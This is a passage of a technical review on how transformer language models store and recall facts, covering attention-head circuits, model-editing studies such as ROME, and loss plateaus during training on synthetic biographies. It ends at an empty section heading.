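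Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore tends to reach the final position before information about the subject. This held regardless of which came first in the prompt.

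Geva and colleagues next tested what the attention heads bring from the subject. They read each layer's combined attention output at the final position with the logit lens, and counted an extraction event when the top word was the model's eventual answer. At least one layer of GPT-2 XL produced such an event for 68.2% of the prompts. When they blocked attention to the subject in all layers, the figure fell to 30.2%. MLP outputs at the final position produced an event for 31.3% of the prompts, so attention is the main route but not the only one.

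The heads do more than copy the most prominent word from the subject. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and attention raised it to first place. Enrichment also has to happen before extraction. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

Some of the stored knowledge appears to be in the attention heads themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied the vectors of the subject's tokens by each head's value and output matrices, without running the model. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head ranked the answer among its top ten words. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Such a head could store a link from "France" to "French" in its weights.

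### The circuit for France and French

Yao and colleagues traced these steps for a single fact in GPT-2 Medium, using the circuit that ACDC had found for "The official language of France is". They name heads by layer and number, so L14H7 is head 7 in layer 14. The main components are:

| Component | Type | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| L7H14 | Relation head | Promotes names of languages such as "Arabic"; strongest influence on L14H7 |
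| L14H13 | Relation head | Promotes "language" and "Language"; feeds MLP17 |
| L14H7 | Mover head | Reads from "France" and promotes "French"; feeds MLP17 and the output |
| MLP17 | MLP | Combines earlier contributions; "French" then ranks first |
| L18H14 | Relation head | Helps raise the probability of "French" further |
| L20H6 | Mover head | Helps raise the probability of "French" further |

One more head, L15H0, also feeds MLP17. After that layer, "French" stays at the top and its probability grows.

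Ablation provides evidence that the heads have different roles. When Yao and colleagues ablated the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the model still produced languages but no longer matched them to the country. When they ablated the relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely. They also describe mixture heads, which attend to both the subject and the relation. In their experiments, these usually behaved like mover heads.

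Yao and colleagues conclude that L14H7 extracts the answer, "French". Under the logit lens, the head's output already contains "French", and the circuit includes an edge that takes this output directly to the final prediction without passing through MLP17. Other researchers had proposed that such heads carry the subject, here "France", unchanged to the final position, and that a later MLP converts it into "French". If L14H7 simply copied the subject, "France" should be prominent at the final position, but Yao and colleagues found that its probability there was almost zero in every layer.

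The low probability of "France" is weaker evidence than the direct edge, because a vector can carry information that the logit lens does not show. The direct edge is stronger because a bare copy of "France" sent straight to the output would not promote "French". Even so, L14H7 could both promote "French" itself and pass the country on to MLP17. Researchers could test this by replacing only the input MLP17 receives from L14H7 with that head's output from a prompt about Italy. If the head also passes on the country, MLP17 should then promote "Italian".

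Yao and colleagues see another difference from the account of Geva and colleagues. In GPT-2 Medium, the right answer rose gradually through the early and middle layers instead of appearing late. The two accounts may disagree less than this suggests, because layer 14 of 24 is already past the middle of the network, and the fact-bearing heads in GPT-2 XL begin at about the same relative depth. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the answer rose abruptly over a few layers rather than gradually, and fewer heads had a clear role.

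Heads in these circuits can contribute to multiple facts and even multiple relations. L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, and L21H12 appears in those for a country's language, a city's country and a person's birthplace. Ablating either head to study French would therefore probably affect many other answers.

### The right answer as the largest sum

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several groups of components in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, each raise the scores of a different set of candidate answers. The right answer scores highest because it is in more than one set. Extraction in this model is therefore less selective than a database query, in which the relation would select one attribute of the subject and the heads would return only that attribute.

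Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the fact that the final vector is a sum. Apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation, the logit z of a token t is the sum of what each component c contributes to it:

$$z_t = \sum_c u_t \cdot c$$

Here u_t is the column of the unembedding matrix for token t, and c also stands for the component's output vector (the token's starting vector counts as one component). Chughtai and colleagues extended this to single source tokens. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the part of its contribution that comes from position j is

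$$a_{ij}\; u_t \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

They used these numbers to classify the heads for each relation as subject heads, relation heads or mixed heads. A subject head's contribution to the right answer came more than ten times as much from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. For a relation head, the ratio was reversed, and mixed heads fell in between.

Subject heads promote attributes of the subject largely regardless of the question. For example, one promoted "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question regardless of the subject, such as a range of capitals after "has the capital city". When the researchers replaced the top relation heads' outputs with their outputs on other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads carry little information about the subject. Mixed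 heads promote both attributes of the subject and possible answers to the question. MLPs at the final position promote all the possible answers without promoting the correct one more than the others.

The following example uses invented logits for "The official language of France is":

| Source | French | Italian | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
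| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLPs at the final position | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The subject heads alone do not distinguish "French" from "Paris", and the relation heads and MLPs score "Italian" highest, but the sum of all the scores is highest for "French". If these were the only three tokens in the vocabulary, "French" would have a probability of 0.94, "Italian" 0.05 and "Paris" 0.02. Without the subject heads, "French" and "Italian" would tie at 5.0, which resembles Yao and colleagues' finding that other languages became more likely when they ablated a mover head. Without the relation heads, "French" would still lead, but the probability of "Paris" would rise to 0.12.

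This account can explain why Geva and colleagues found no extraction event in the attention layers for almost a third of the prompts. An answer can have the highest total without being the top word in any one layer. The account also fits a result from Yao and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 and TinyLlama two-step questions, such as the official currency of the home country of a named person. When they deleted the first step, leaving the equivalent of "the official currency of [person]", the models could still give the right answer. A sum of associations with the person and with currencies would produce that answer even though the shortened question makes little sense.

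Chughtai and colleagues do not explain why training produces such sums, but they suggest that several shallow circuits are easier for a model to build than one deep one. They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6. Alternatively, it could give the number one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then answer yes if the total exceeds 1.5.

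The evidence is limited to a small, handwritten dataset and to prompts for which the right answer ranked in the model's top ten. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The heads are also less independent than their labels make them sound. The attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the relation, and in GPT-2 Medium the relation head L7H14 seems to activate the mover head L14H7. In larger models, Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject. So the relation may partly guide which facts are extracted about the subject and partly add candidate answers of its own.

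### The dispute over where facts are stored

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues took a much more local view of storage and tried to trace facts to individual MLP neurons. Their method scores each neuron with integrated gradients while raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. Neurons that score above a threshold are candidate "knowledge neurons", and the researchers then attributed a fact to about two to five of them. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely.

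Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely before a noun. It also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often accompanies a plural one. The neuron seemed to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Editing such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite success rates of about 2% to 48%, depending on the model and dataset.

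These results are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons holds a fact. They are weaker evidence against the idea that MLPs as a whole store facts, because a model could lose five neurons and still recall a fact spread over many neurons and heads.

Another line of evidence comes from editing weights. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first computes a key k* for the subject by averaging the neuron activations at its last token over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, and changes the matrix so that k* returns v*:

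$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - W k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

Multiplying both sides by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the MLP normally receives and helps limit damage to other memories. On one test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their view that middle MLPs store facts.

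Niu and colleagues found that the edits did not carry over to other statements with the same content. After ROME changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After an edit made the model refer people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still referred people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The researchers conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they do not regard as knowledge.

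The failure to reverse an edited fact is weak support for that conclusion, because unedited models trained on "A is B" also often fail to learn "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism they found would lead to this failure, because enriching A and extracting B doesn't build a path from B to A. A model can have a real memory of a fact that works in only one direction. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because the direction stays the same and only the wording of the subject changes.

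Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

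ROME may leave little variation to explain, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average across all the combinations, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

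Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the stream. A successful edit therefore does not show that the original fact was stored at the edited layer, so the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues loses one piece of its evidence. The tracing results still hold because they concern which vectors carry information during a run, and Hase and colleagues still consider them informative about this.

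Yao and colleagues saw how such an override might work in a circuit. Before a ROME edit whose new answer was "Intel", the mover head L15H3 passed on the word "controller" from the subject, and after the edit it passed on "Intel". The edit had added a strong signal at the subject, which the model's existing components carried to the end. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server, so the signal affected more than the intended fact.

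### Tests on newer models

The studies supporting this account mostly used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing and knockout on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Meta's LLaMA 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested each model on 100 facts that it could already complete.

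In GPT-2 XL and most of the LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the older work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention outputs also had large effects. The researchers then severed the layers in which the effects were most concentrated, by holding their outputs at the corrupted values. The table gives the resulting loss of the restoration effect for the four models they discuss most:

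| Model | Loss when severing attention | Loss when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter most in every model, including the Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues think severing understates the role of attention, because information can take other paths around a severed layer. So they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token and measured how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention substantially reduced that number. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

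The experiment does not establish this, because early attention also has to join the fragments of a name. Without it, the last position in "Pietro Mennea" would receive only "nea", and the related words would disappear even if MLPs stored every fact about him. Choe and colleagues name the way models divide subjects into tokens and details of architecture as possible causes of the difference, but say that the cause remains unclear. The results also do not divide neatly by model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout test, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Comparing one-token subjects such as "France" with longer names in the same model would help to distinguish joining tokens from storing facts.

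## How recall heads form while the loss stands still

The experiments behind this account of recall studied fully trained models, so they could not show the order in which the steps appear during training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights on biographies of invented people and tested the models' recall at about 50 checkpoints. For a long stretch of training, the loss barely moved and the models could recall almost nothing about any individual, but their attention heads were learning to attend to the person's name.

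### Biographies of invented people

Each person has a unique name, drawn from 810 million combinations, and six attributes: birthplace, birth date, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute with the help of a language model. A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, and every sentence contains the person's full name.

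In every template, the name and the words for the relation come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". To predict "Statistics", the model therefore has to complete a fact triple from its subject and relation. This lets the researchers measure recall from the loss on such tokens, without first training the model to answer questions.

For each person, they used 20 of the 25 templates for training and kept five for testing. A model that had only memorised its training sentences would fail the test, because it had never seen that person in the five test templates. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) showed how much varied wording matters when they trained Pythia-160M on similar biographies in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. With five biographies per person, the model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly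 in 95% of test cases. With one, it did so in only 15%, although its accuracy on the training sentences was 96%.

Zucchet and colleagues' standard model has 8 layers with 8 heads each, and 44 million parameters outside its token embeddings. They trained it for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies, or about 2 million biographies. With the usual population of 64,000 people, each person appeared about 32 times, each time in a newly generated biography.

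### The loss of a model that knows nobody

A model can lower its loss on the attribute tokens by learning which values occur and how often, without learning anything about individual people. The lowest loss it can reach this way is the no-knowledge baseline, which equals the entropy of the values. Since the researchers drew the values uniformly, a model at this baseline gives each of n possible values a probability of 1/n, and its loss is ln n.

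| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 cities | 6.68 |
| Current city | 800 cities | 6.68 |
| Employer | 500 companies | 6.21 |
| University | 200 universities | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 majors | 4.61 |
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 31 days | 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one. The baseline is the average over the six attributes:

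$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} \ln n_k \approx 6.8$$

This is the loss from guessing uniformly among about 880 values. Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over a value's tokens instead of averaging it, so the baseline does not depend on how many tokens a company's name has.

A model whose loss is below 6.8 on unseen wordings must have learned something about particular people. A loss above 6.8 can mean either that the model has not yet learned which values occur or that it gives high probability to wrong values. Spreading probability evenly over 800 cities gives a loss of 6.7 nats. If the model puts most of its probability on one wrong city and leaves the right one 0.0001, the loss is 9.2 nats.

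The average hides large differences between attributes. The birth date alone makes up more than a quarter of the total, and it is harder to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which used similar biographies mixed with web text, reports lower accuracy for birth dates than for other attributes and explains the gap by the much larger number of possible dates.

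### Three phases

In a very short first phase, the loss on the attribute tokens fell to the baseline. The model had learned that a city follows "is a native of" and which cities appear there, so it predicted about as well as an ideal model with no information about specific individuals.

The loss then stayed at the baseline, and accuracy stayed close to zero. In this second phase, a model completing "James Frida Zhu is a native of" gives each of the 800 cities a probability of about 0.00125, so any wrong answer is a low-probability guess rather than a confident error.

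In the third phase, the loss fell below the baseline and the model gradually learned which values belonged to which people. In the same phase, it began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the population in tests with 4,000 to 256,000 people. If the population doubles and the batch size stays the same, each person appears half as often, so a plateau that doubles in length ends after each person has appeared about the same number of times. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The weights may be at a saddle point, where the loss surface is nearly flat and each training step reduces the loss only slightly. Or the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values belong to that person. They think the near-proportional growth favours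 the second explanation, though both could be true.

The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models of up to 400 million parameters. They appeared again when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent design, which carries information forward through the text in a running memory, so the plateau is not specific to attention. Wang and colleagues also saw the plateau with biographies of 100,000 people, regardless of how many they wrote per person.

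### Training with borrowed attention patterns

Zucchet and colleagues used attention patching to test whether anything useful happens inside the model during the plateau, when the loss is flat. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then trained a new model from the same initial weights. At each layer, the new model used the attention patterns that one frozen reference checkpoint computed on the same text, in place of its own. The new model still had to learn everything else, including what its heads copied and what its MLPs stored.

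Unlike activation patching, this method changes the whole course of training and measures how well the new model learns. If the heads had made no progress during the plateau, patterns from its beginning and end would have been equally useful.

The later the reference checkpoint, the faster the new model learned, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

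The reference model computes the patterns from the person's name, so they may carry some of what it has learned about that person. This could help explain the results with fully trained reference models, but it is a poor explanation for the gains during the plateau, when the reference model had learned almost nothing about individuals.

Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception to the trend, performing considerably worse than those of an untrained model. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so the name gets at least a small share. At steps 500 and 1,000, the heads attended more to the words that express the relation, which are all a model needs to learn which values occur. The name then received less attention than it would have by chance, so the pattern that helped the model most in the first phase hindered it in the next.

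The experiment replaced the patterns of all heads at once, so it shows that attention is the bottleneck but not which heads matter. Zucchet and colleagues therefore looked at where the heads attended when the model predicted the first token of a value. Attention to the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau, as one would expect if mover heads were forming.

Another part of recall formed much earlier. Within a few hundred steps, first-layer heads attended from the last token of a name to its other tokens, which is necessary for joining them. The researchers suspect this is specific to their data, where joining the name also helps predict which template comes next.

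They acknowledge that this second analysis is purely correlational and relies on a simplified picture of recall that leaves out how the relation reaches the final position. The analysis also ignores the values that the heads copy. Ablating the heads at successive checkpoints would be a stronger test of when the model begins to depend on them.

### Why the error signal misses the name

Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau as a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a network should change after a wrong prediction. Training sends an error signal backwards from the prediction through the same connections that carried information forwards. If a head at position i gives position j the weight a_ij, the signal that reaches the value vector at j is

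$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_{ij}\, W_O^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i}$$

where L is the loss and A_i is the head's output. The attention weight therefore also determines how strongly a wrong answer can change what the model stores at j.

Suppose a head attends equally to all 50 available tokens when the model has to name James Frida Zhu's employer. The last token of the name then receives 0.02 of the signal. If the head learns to give that token a weight of 0.8, the signal there becomes 40 times as strong.

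When attention is spread evenly, most of the training signal goes to tokens such as "works" and "for", which also occur in other people's biographies. One biography pushes the model to predict Global Dynamics after these words, and the next pushes it towards another company. Over many biographies, the model is pushed towards the general distribution of employers, which it has already learned by the end of the first phase. The name is the only place where a correction for one person doesn't interfere with corrections for others, but it receives very little of the signal.

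The difficulty is circular. An MLP can store facts about a person efficiently only once heads attend to the name, but heads gain little from attending to the name until something useful is stored there. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how a model can get out of this circle, using a toy model simple enough to analyse. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of length d, and the target depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn where to look and what to do with the vector it finds there. Let w measure how far the weights have learned the right transformation, and Δa how far the attention score of the relevant position exceeds the others. Early in training, these two quantities follow

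$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + \Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

Both w and Δa start at zero, so at first only w can grow. After a tenth of the time T√d, w has reached 0.10 and Δa only 0.005. From then on, each speeds up the other, and after a long plateau the loss drops suddenly. The plateau lasts longer when the relevant token is among more tokens or when the vectors have more dimensions. The same research team found this kind of plateau in two-layer transformers, although its length scaled somewhat differently with T and d.

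*How do language models learn facts?* concludes that the attention circuits emerge before the memories in the MLPs. In the toy model, however, the weights have to learn a little first, or attention would have nothing to find. The two results are compatible if the earliest memories are too weak to affect the model's answers. The heads and the memories would then grow together, but the memories would become measurable only after the heads were largely in place.

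If attention is the bottleneck, giving a new model trained MLPs should help much less than giving it trained attention patterns. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. They fixed some components at their final values and retrained the others from random weights. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention pattern, but it remained when they fixed only the MLP or only the embeddings.

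They also scaled the attention to the relevant numbers during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged it. This is strong evidence for the role of attention in this task, but the task is arithmetic and requires no memory of individual facts. A finished MLP might help more in a model trained on biographies, because it would already hold much of what the model has to learn.

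### Relation first, subject later

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already proved that a plateau of this kind must occur in a simplified model. Each sequence in their task has one subject token and one relation token at random positions among irrelevant tokens. The model must predict the attribute that matches this subject and relation. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers, so the relation alone narrows the choice to that set.

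The model is a single linear attention head, meaning one without the softmax. Nichani and colleagues proved that training eventually brings its loss to zero. They also proved that, if there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for relations grow first while those for subjects stay close to zero. At some point, the model's prediction is almost exactly the distribution of answers given the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at that point, the model would name the capital of a random country.

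In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started at about 3.5, the logarithm of the total number of answers (ln 32). It paused at the no-knowledge baseline of ln 8, about 2.1, before falling to zero. The proof requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects for R relations with D possible answers each, which would be 128 here, so the plateau can appear well outside the theorem's conditions. It also appeared in a run with ordinary softmax attention.

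Nichani and colleagues call this stage "hallucination", but the model's wrong answers are guesses spread over D possibilities rather than confident errors.

The relation comes first because the model sees each relation much more often than each subject. With 4 relations and 16 subjects, a given relation appears in a quarter of the sequences and a given subject in a sixteenth. The imbalance is much larger in the biographies, since all of them state an employer but only one in 64,000 is about James Frida Zhu.

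Wang and colleagues use this imbalance to explain the plateau. In their theory of a one-layer model, training updates the associations of template words more often than those of names, so the template words converge first. The template words also receive more attention, and for a while the model predicts almost entirely from them. To check this, the researchers compared a checkpoint from the plateau with one from the end of training. Answers to the same template varied less at the plateau, as expected if the model largely ignored the name. This confirms how the model behaves during the plateau, but it is weaker evidence for the theory's account of the cause.

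Attention patching helps separate the two explanations. Names were exactly as rare in training for Zucchet and colleagues' patched models as for the reference model, yet the patched models had no plateau when they received good attention patterns. The rarity of names therefore can't produce the plateau on its own, but it may explain why heads take so long to learn to attend to the name.

Theories based on linear attention also call for some caution. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared softmax and linear attention on a task that requires copying the previous token. As they increased the training data, softmax attention jumped from averaging over all tokens to copying the right one, while linear attention made the same change gradually. A proof for linear attention may therefore predict the order of learning correctly but be wrong about how sudden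 each step is in a real transformer.

### Where the facts go once the heads can find them

The explanation by Zucchet and colleagues assigns storage to the MLPs and retrieval to the heads. Nichani and colleagues proved that a transformer does not have to divide the work in this way. They start from a single matrix W that stores pairs of vectors by adding up their products:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

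Here e_x is the vector for an input x, such as a country, and u_f(x) is the vector for its answer. Multiplying W by e_x returns u_f(x) plus contributions from the other pairs. If the vectors are random and have enough dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular, so these contributions are small and the right answer still scores highest. A d-by-d matrix can store about d² pairs this way, up to logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an answer. Capacity then grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters rather than the number of dimensions.

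The value and output matrices of attention heads can serve as such a memory, and so can an MLP. Nichani and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in their task if the number of either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts. In their experiments, more attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP.

The same holds for models closer to those of Zucchet and colleagues. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes an 8-layer transformer without MLPs that was trained on similar biographies of 4,000 people until it recalled all their attributes perfectly. Its facts must be in the attention matrices or the embeddings. This makes it more plausible that some models, such as the Qwen models Choe and colleagues tested, store some of their facts in attention, but it does not show that they do.

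Embeddings may contribute more to factual recall than the theory of Nichani and colleagues allows, because that theory keeps them random and fixed. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that learned embeddings can encode the relations between subjects and attributes directly. They prove that, in a controlled one-layer setting, the length of such embeddings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

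### Uneven data and a smaller first class

Mover heads are useful for more than one person. A head that attends to the name and copies the employer works for anyone whose employer the model has stored. If so, a model should be able to form its heads on a few people it meets often and then use them for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people more common than others. They gave the i-th person a probability of

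$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often in the text, and a larger α makes the first people on the list appear more often. For every population size, the plateau shortened as α increased and was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Above that range it grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated the text.

Uneven data shortens the plateau, so the model starts to acquire knowledge sooner, but it then learns more slowly about rare people, who make up most of the population. With 64,000 people, the standard amount of training and α = 0.7, the most common person would appear about 23,000 times and the rarest about 10 times, instead of 32 times each. Half the population would appear 16 times or fewer. Uneven data therefore helped most when there were many people or few training steps, because the plateau would otherwise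 have taken up much of the training.

A training schedule can avoid much of this drawback. In a schedule the researchers call a warm-up, the model trained first on a small group of people and then on the whole population, with everyone equally common in each stage. With 128,000 people, the best model trained this way recalled 94.9% of the attributes. To check whether it had gained simply from concentrating on fewer people, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.7% of their attributes, or 63.3% of the attributes for the full population. The model with the warm-up must therefore have learned a great deal about the people added in the second stage.

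Changing the training data, instead of the model's internals, produced this result, which supports the idea that heads formed on one group also serve another. The exact size of the effect is less certain because the researchers chose the best of a limited set of schedules, and most of the results come from a single training run per setting. The exceptions are the main experiment on the three phases and the one on population size.

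The toy model in *The emergence of sparse attention* gives a reason for the benefit. If one particular vector appears at the relevant position in a share p of the sequences, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 64 and p = 0.2, the plateau shrinks to about 56% of its length without repetition. The model quickly learns how to process the repeated vector, which trains attention to select the relevant token, and the improved attention then helps the model learn all the other vectors. Repeating the relevant token within a sequence also helps. In small transformers that had to recall pairs from earlier in the text, repetition within a sequence made learning up to 4 times as fast, and repetition across sequences made it up to 2 times as fast. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent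 value in the text, that failed on data without repetition.

Ordinary text mentions some things far more often than others, so a similar trade-off may affect real language models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes an early phase in which models comparing countries by area or economy relied on how often the text mentioned each country. This phase was strong when the natural text mentioned some countries far more often than others, and nearly disappeared when the researchers evened out the mentions in all the training data. The uneven frequencies that help recall heads form could therefore also encourage a model to rely on frequency itself.

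Zucchet and colleagues suspect that models trained on natural text go through similar plateaus whenever a task depends on a circuit that has yet to form. They add that a model does not retain the specific facts it reads before a plateau ends, and suggest using synthetic data for that stage. The plateaus would be hard to see in a large model, because different kinds of facts could have plateaus at different times. The loss averaged over all tokens could then fall smoothly even if each kind of recall began abruptly.

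## How attention heads change over the pretraining of larger models

If a large model passes through many overlapping plateaus, its average loss won't show when its recall heads form. Researchers have to examine the heads at successive checkpoints, and few developers publish enough checkpoints for this. The main exceptions are EleutherAI, which released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models. In both families, heads keep changing long after the model has learned to give the right answers.

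### Following 160 facts through OLMo-7B

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied factual recall in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They used 40 checkpoints taken between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, about 21 billion tokens apart, plus the final model, trained on 2,731 billion tokens.

Their 160 facts cover ten relations. For three of these, the answer is a person, either the author of a book, the director of a film or the head of a company. The researchers call the other seven location-based, although they include the sports athletes play and the official languages of countries, as in the prompt "In France, the official language is".

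At each checkpoint, the researchers traced information flow routes for every token of each sentence. This took little enough compute to repeat 41 times on a model of this size. Activation patching would have taken too much, so the results are only correlational.

The researchers then sorted the heads by how widely they contributed. Let c_ft be 1 if a head is in the route for token t of the sentence about fact f, and 0 otherwise. The head's score for a role is

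$$s = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|T_f|} \sum_{t \in T_f} c_{ft}$$

where F is a set of facts and T_f is a set of tokens in the sentence about f. The head qualifies for the role if s is above 0.1. The four roles differ in the tokens and facts they cover:

| Role | Tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| General | The whole sentence | All 160 |
| Entity | The subject and the answer | All 160 |
| Relation-answer | The answer | All facts of one relation |
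| Fact-answer | The answer | One fact |

If a head qualifies for several roles, it counts only under the one listed highest in the table. Heads that qualify for none count as inactive, though they may still be active on other kinds of text.

These roles do not correspond to the mover heads and relation heads of earlier studies. A mover head that brings in the right language for many countries would count as a relation-answer head, or as a general head if it also contributed to enough other tokens. A fact-answer head contributes to very few answers, but it does not necessarily store or extract a fact.

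A single additional answer can also change a fact-answer head into a relation-answer head. The dataset has 14 facts about official languages. Suppose each answer is a single token and a head is in the route for "French" but for no other language. Its score for the relation is 1/14, or 0.07, so it is a fact-answer head. If it also enters the route for Egypt's "Arabic", its score rises to 2/14, or 0.14, and it becomes a relation-answer head.

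### More heads, and more specialised ones

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of all heads:

| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The numbers for entity heads are the totals minus the heads in other roles. General heads stayed the largest group, but their share of the active heads fell from 83% to 55%. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that a model relies on general heads first and develops specialised ones later.

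The data support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. By the first checkpoint measured, OLMo-7B had already trained on 20 billion tokens, and it ranked the correct official language among its ten most likely next tokens for all 14 countries. The model could have gone through a short phase of learning which languages exist, or a plateau like the one in the small models trained on biographies, before that checkpoint.

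The MLPs changed much less. Most remained general throughout, and those in the middle and later layers almost never changed roles. The main exception came at around 150 billion tokens, when many general MLPs became relation-answer MLPs.

Some of this stability comes from the method. OLMo-7B has only one MLP per layer, so the researchers labelled 32 MLPs, compared with 1,024 attention heads, and they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. They point out that both choices could make MLPs look more general than they are. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and new facts could change many of them without changing the MLP's label, so the stable labels are not evidence that the stored facts are stable.

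### Which facts the model learned first

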